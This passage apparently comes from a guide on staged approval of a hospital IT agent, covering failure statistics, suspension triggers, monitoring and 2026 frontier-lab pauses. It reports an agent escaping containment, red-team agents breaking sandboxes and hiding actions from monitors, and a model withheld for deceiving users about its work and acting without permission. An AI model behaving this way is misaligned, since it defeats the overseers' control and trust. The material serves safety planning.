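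Developers of self-driving cars often drive a car until it fails, fix the fault and drive on. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that this process may never make the car safe enough if very many faults remain and each is very rare.

Suppose two agents each fail once a day on average. The first has ten kinds of failure, and each occurs about every ten days. The second has 10,000 kinds, and each occurs about every 27 years. If staff permanently fix every kind of failure the first time they see it, the first agent's failure rate falls by about 95% in 30 days. The second agent's rate falls by less than 4% in a year, because staff have fixed only about 360 of its 10,000 kinds of failure.

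The two records look much the same for the first few days. They differ once the first agent starts repeating earlier kinds of failure while the second keeps failing in new ways. In the group's trial, only about 8% of the latest failures were of new kinds, so its agent seems closer to the first, at least for tasks like last year's.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a good fix often stops several related failures. Koopman's answer was that, to stay safe, a car must cope with novelty and recognise when it has met something unexpected. Restricting how many computers the hospital agent can reach limits the damage from all 10,000 kinds of failure.

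### Fifteen surprises in a week

The estimate from the trial was 0.8 surprises a day at full workload, or 5.6 a week. Suppose the first week of stage 1 produces 15. If surprises occur independently and at the predicted rate, the chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 1,400 under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events.

The prediction is also uncertain because it depends on just 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once. The group can allow for this by comparing the two counts directly. The trial and the week together had 27 such events in 44,000 tasks, and the week accounted for 32% of those tasks. If the true rate was the same in both, about 8.6 of the 27 events would be expected in the week, and the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.9%. That is more than ten times the chance given by the first calculation, but still low.

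The staff should first check whether one damaged update caused all 15 failures, or whether the technicians are sorting failures more finely than the testers did. If neither is true, the trial probably did not represent real use. The group then loses its grounds for believing that severe failures occur in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, because that limit came from the same trial. It should suspend the approval until the agent passes a new trial with tasks drawn from current requests.

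A first week with no surprises would also be suspicious. If the prediction were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 270, so it is more likely that technicians are not reporting what they see.

### Triggers and the person who must act

A trigger is an event that narrows, suspends or ends the approval. The group should write down each trigger beforehand, with the response and the person responsible for it:

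| Trigger | Response | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login works at a second hospital, or the agent uses an account nobody gave it | Cut off the agent and end the approval | Duty technician |
| 15 surprises in a week at full workload | Suspend the approval until the agent passes a new trial | Head of patient safety |
| Ten surprises in a week at full workload | Investigate, and allow no wider stage meanwhile | Head of patient safety |
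| Staff miss a weekly test of the update cap | Return the agent to the previous stage until they have done it | Head of patient safety |
| The model, tools or permissions change | Suspend the approval until someone has assessed the change | IT director |

The two thresholds for surprises differ because false alarms are disruptive. Even if the prediction is exactly right, ten or more surprises will occur in about 6% of weeks, or about three times a year. Fifteen or more would occur about once in 27 years. The thresholds must be lowered when the workload falls. At 500 tasks a day, the prediction from the trial is only 1.4 surprises a week, and seven or more would be about as unlikely as 15 or more at full workload.

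The table should list people by name, with a deputy for every night. The duty technician should be able to cut the agent off without asking anyone, but restarting it should require the board's agreement.

The group must also be able to manage without the agent. If it dismisses its night technicians once the agent is working well, nobody will be left to do 2,000 tasks a day after a suspension. The board will then be under great pressure to judge the 15 surprises harmless. Running one night a month without the agent would show whether the staff can still cope.

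### Catching failures while the agent works

Weekly counts are too slow for a failure that does its damage in 20 minutes. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or alert a person. How much an agent needs them depends on how serious a failure would be, whether people could undo it, and what the agent's design allows, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Since no single check catches everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during it, and across several steps.

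Partnership on AI acknowledges, in a report whose authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Poorly adjusted monitors can also overwhelm the people who read the alerts. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the hospital agent's harmless tasks, or 20 a day. If the agent makes a severe error at most once in 10,000 tasks, or once every five days, at least 99% of the alarms will be false. If each false alarm stops the agent for 15 minutes, it loses five hours a day.

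The group could let the detector stop the agent only before actions that staff cannot undo, and leave the other alarms for the morning. A detector also flags only what looks unusual, so it would probably have missed the note about bed 4, which looked ordinary.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI divides the life of an advanced model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The research stage is not necessarily the safest, even though it has no customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers may set up to 10,000 agents to work on one problem, and the agents take many actions that nobody watches individually.

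At the internal stage, OpenAI's employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. It also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would act. Before external release, it runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. The hospital group could also review the alarms from its own earlier stages.

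Deciding whether the protections are sufficient for the next stage still takes a good deal of judgement, and the people making that decision work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### The pauses of 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model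 Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

Straight after the attack, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then decided job by job what could restart. Safety research moved to the more secure systems first. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet. It lasted 11 days and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its containment. The agents found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to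 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, with no live internet access during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This claim is narrow because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would notice. Finding so many flaws in 11 days also suggests that more remain. Reviewers in the METR and Redwood Research pilot had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

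The September escape also tested OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Someone was soon checking the alert, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reports. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. A deadline for deciding whether to pause a run is not enough if the means of stopping it doesn't work.

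In November OpenAI introduced its 35-second stop control. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The system that runs the model checks each job's number before producing output. If someone cancels the number or the control fails, the output stops. The hospital group could link its agent's login to the approval in the same way, so that withdrawing the approval would disable the login.

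But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the control, or figures for how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had raised its safety and security requirements. No incident prompted the delay, which is at least six weeks and could last longer if the safeguards are not ready. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help develop a more advanced one. Two weeks may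 be long enough to reveal problems that appear quickly, but not those that take longer to appear.

*ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The company proposes shared rules that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Without such rules, a company has a reason to treat an ambiguous alert as harmless, much as the hospital board would without its night technicians.

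### The model that OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

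The decision shows that a review before release can stop a model. It is weaker evidence that a review would stop a model customers badly wanted, because Sam Altman called the decision normal and said the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so approving each one will require evidence that the faults are gone.

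### Approval after a change

The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is at least as safe as the one it replaces. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model, the agent should go back to stage 1. The old list of failures is still useful, but the old failure rates were measured on a different agent.

A new tool or permission may need less review. The group recalculates the worst outcome, including what the agent could do by combining the new permission with its existing ones. The agent can then use the new permission under a technician's supervision while it continues its other work. Changes to the agent's instructions also need review, even when staff make them to correct unexpected behavior, because wording that prevents one mistake may cause another. Where possible, the group should correct unexpected behavior with a safeguard outside the agent,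 which leaves the tested agent unchanged.

The approval is limited to 12 months partly because gradual changes are easier to miss. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

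After a suspension, the group can test the new safeguards by recreating the situations in which the agent failed. OpenAI did this with a small set of situations in July 2026, before it returned a model that had misbehaved to internal use. Such a test can show that staff have dealt with the failures they know about. For the 15 surprises, the group would need both this test and a new trial, because the surprises suggest that there are other failures staff haven't found.

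### The people who go first

Staged release is a more careful form of the trial and error that David Robinson criticised at OpenAI. The first people to use or depend on the agent bear a risk so that others can learn from its failures, and the patients among them have probably never heard of the agent. If the first failure is irreversible, what others learn from it cannot help the people it harmed.

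Defenders of staged release reply that small stages limit the harm. This is true of harms that grow with the size of the stage. An agent that can reach only office computers can't restart a patient monitor. If it breaks 25 office computers, that is a nuisance, but technicians can repair them.

But some harms are just as large when the stage is small. If the agent published an administrator's password, it would expose all ten hospitals, whether it worked on 25 computers or 5,000. The attack on Hugging Face happened at OpenAI's research stage, before the main model involved had any customers, and it still harmed another company.

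The group should therefore check whether the first stage reduces the harm from each irreversible outcome. If it doesn't, a safeguard that prevents that outcome has to be in place before the agent does any real work, such as keeping administrators' passwords on a system the agent cannot reach. If no safeguard is reliable enough for the board and the clinicians, the group should refuse the agent, however small the first stage is.
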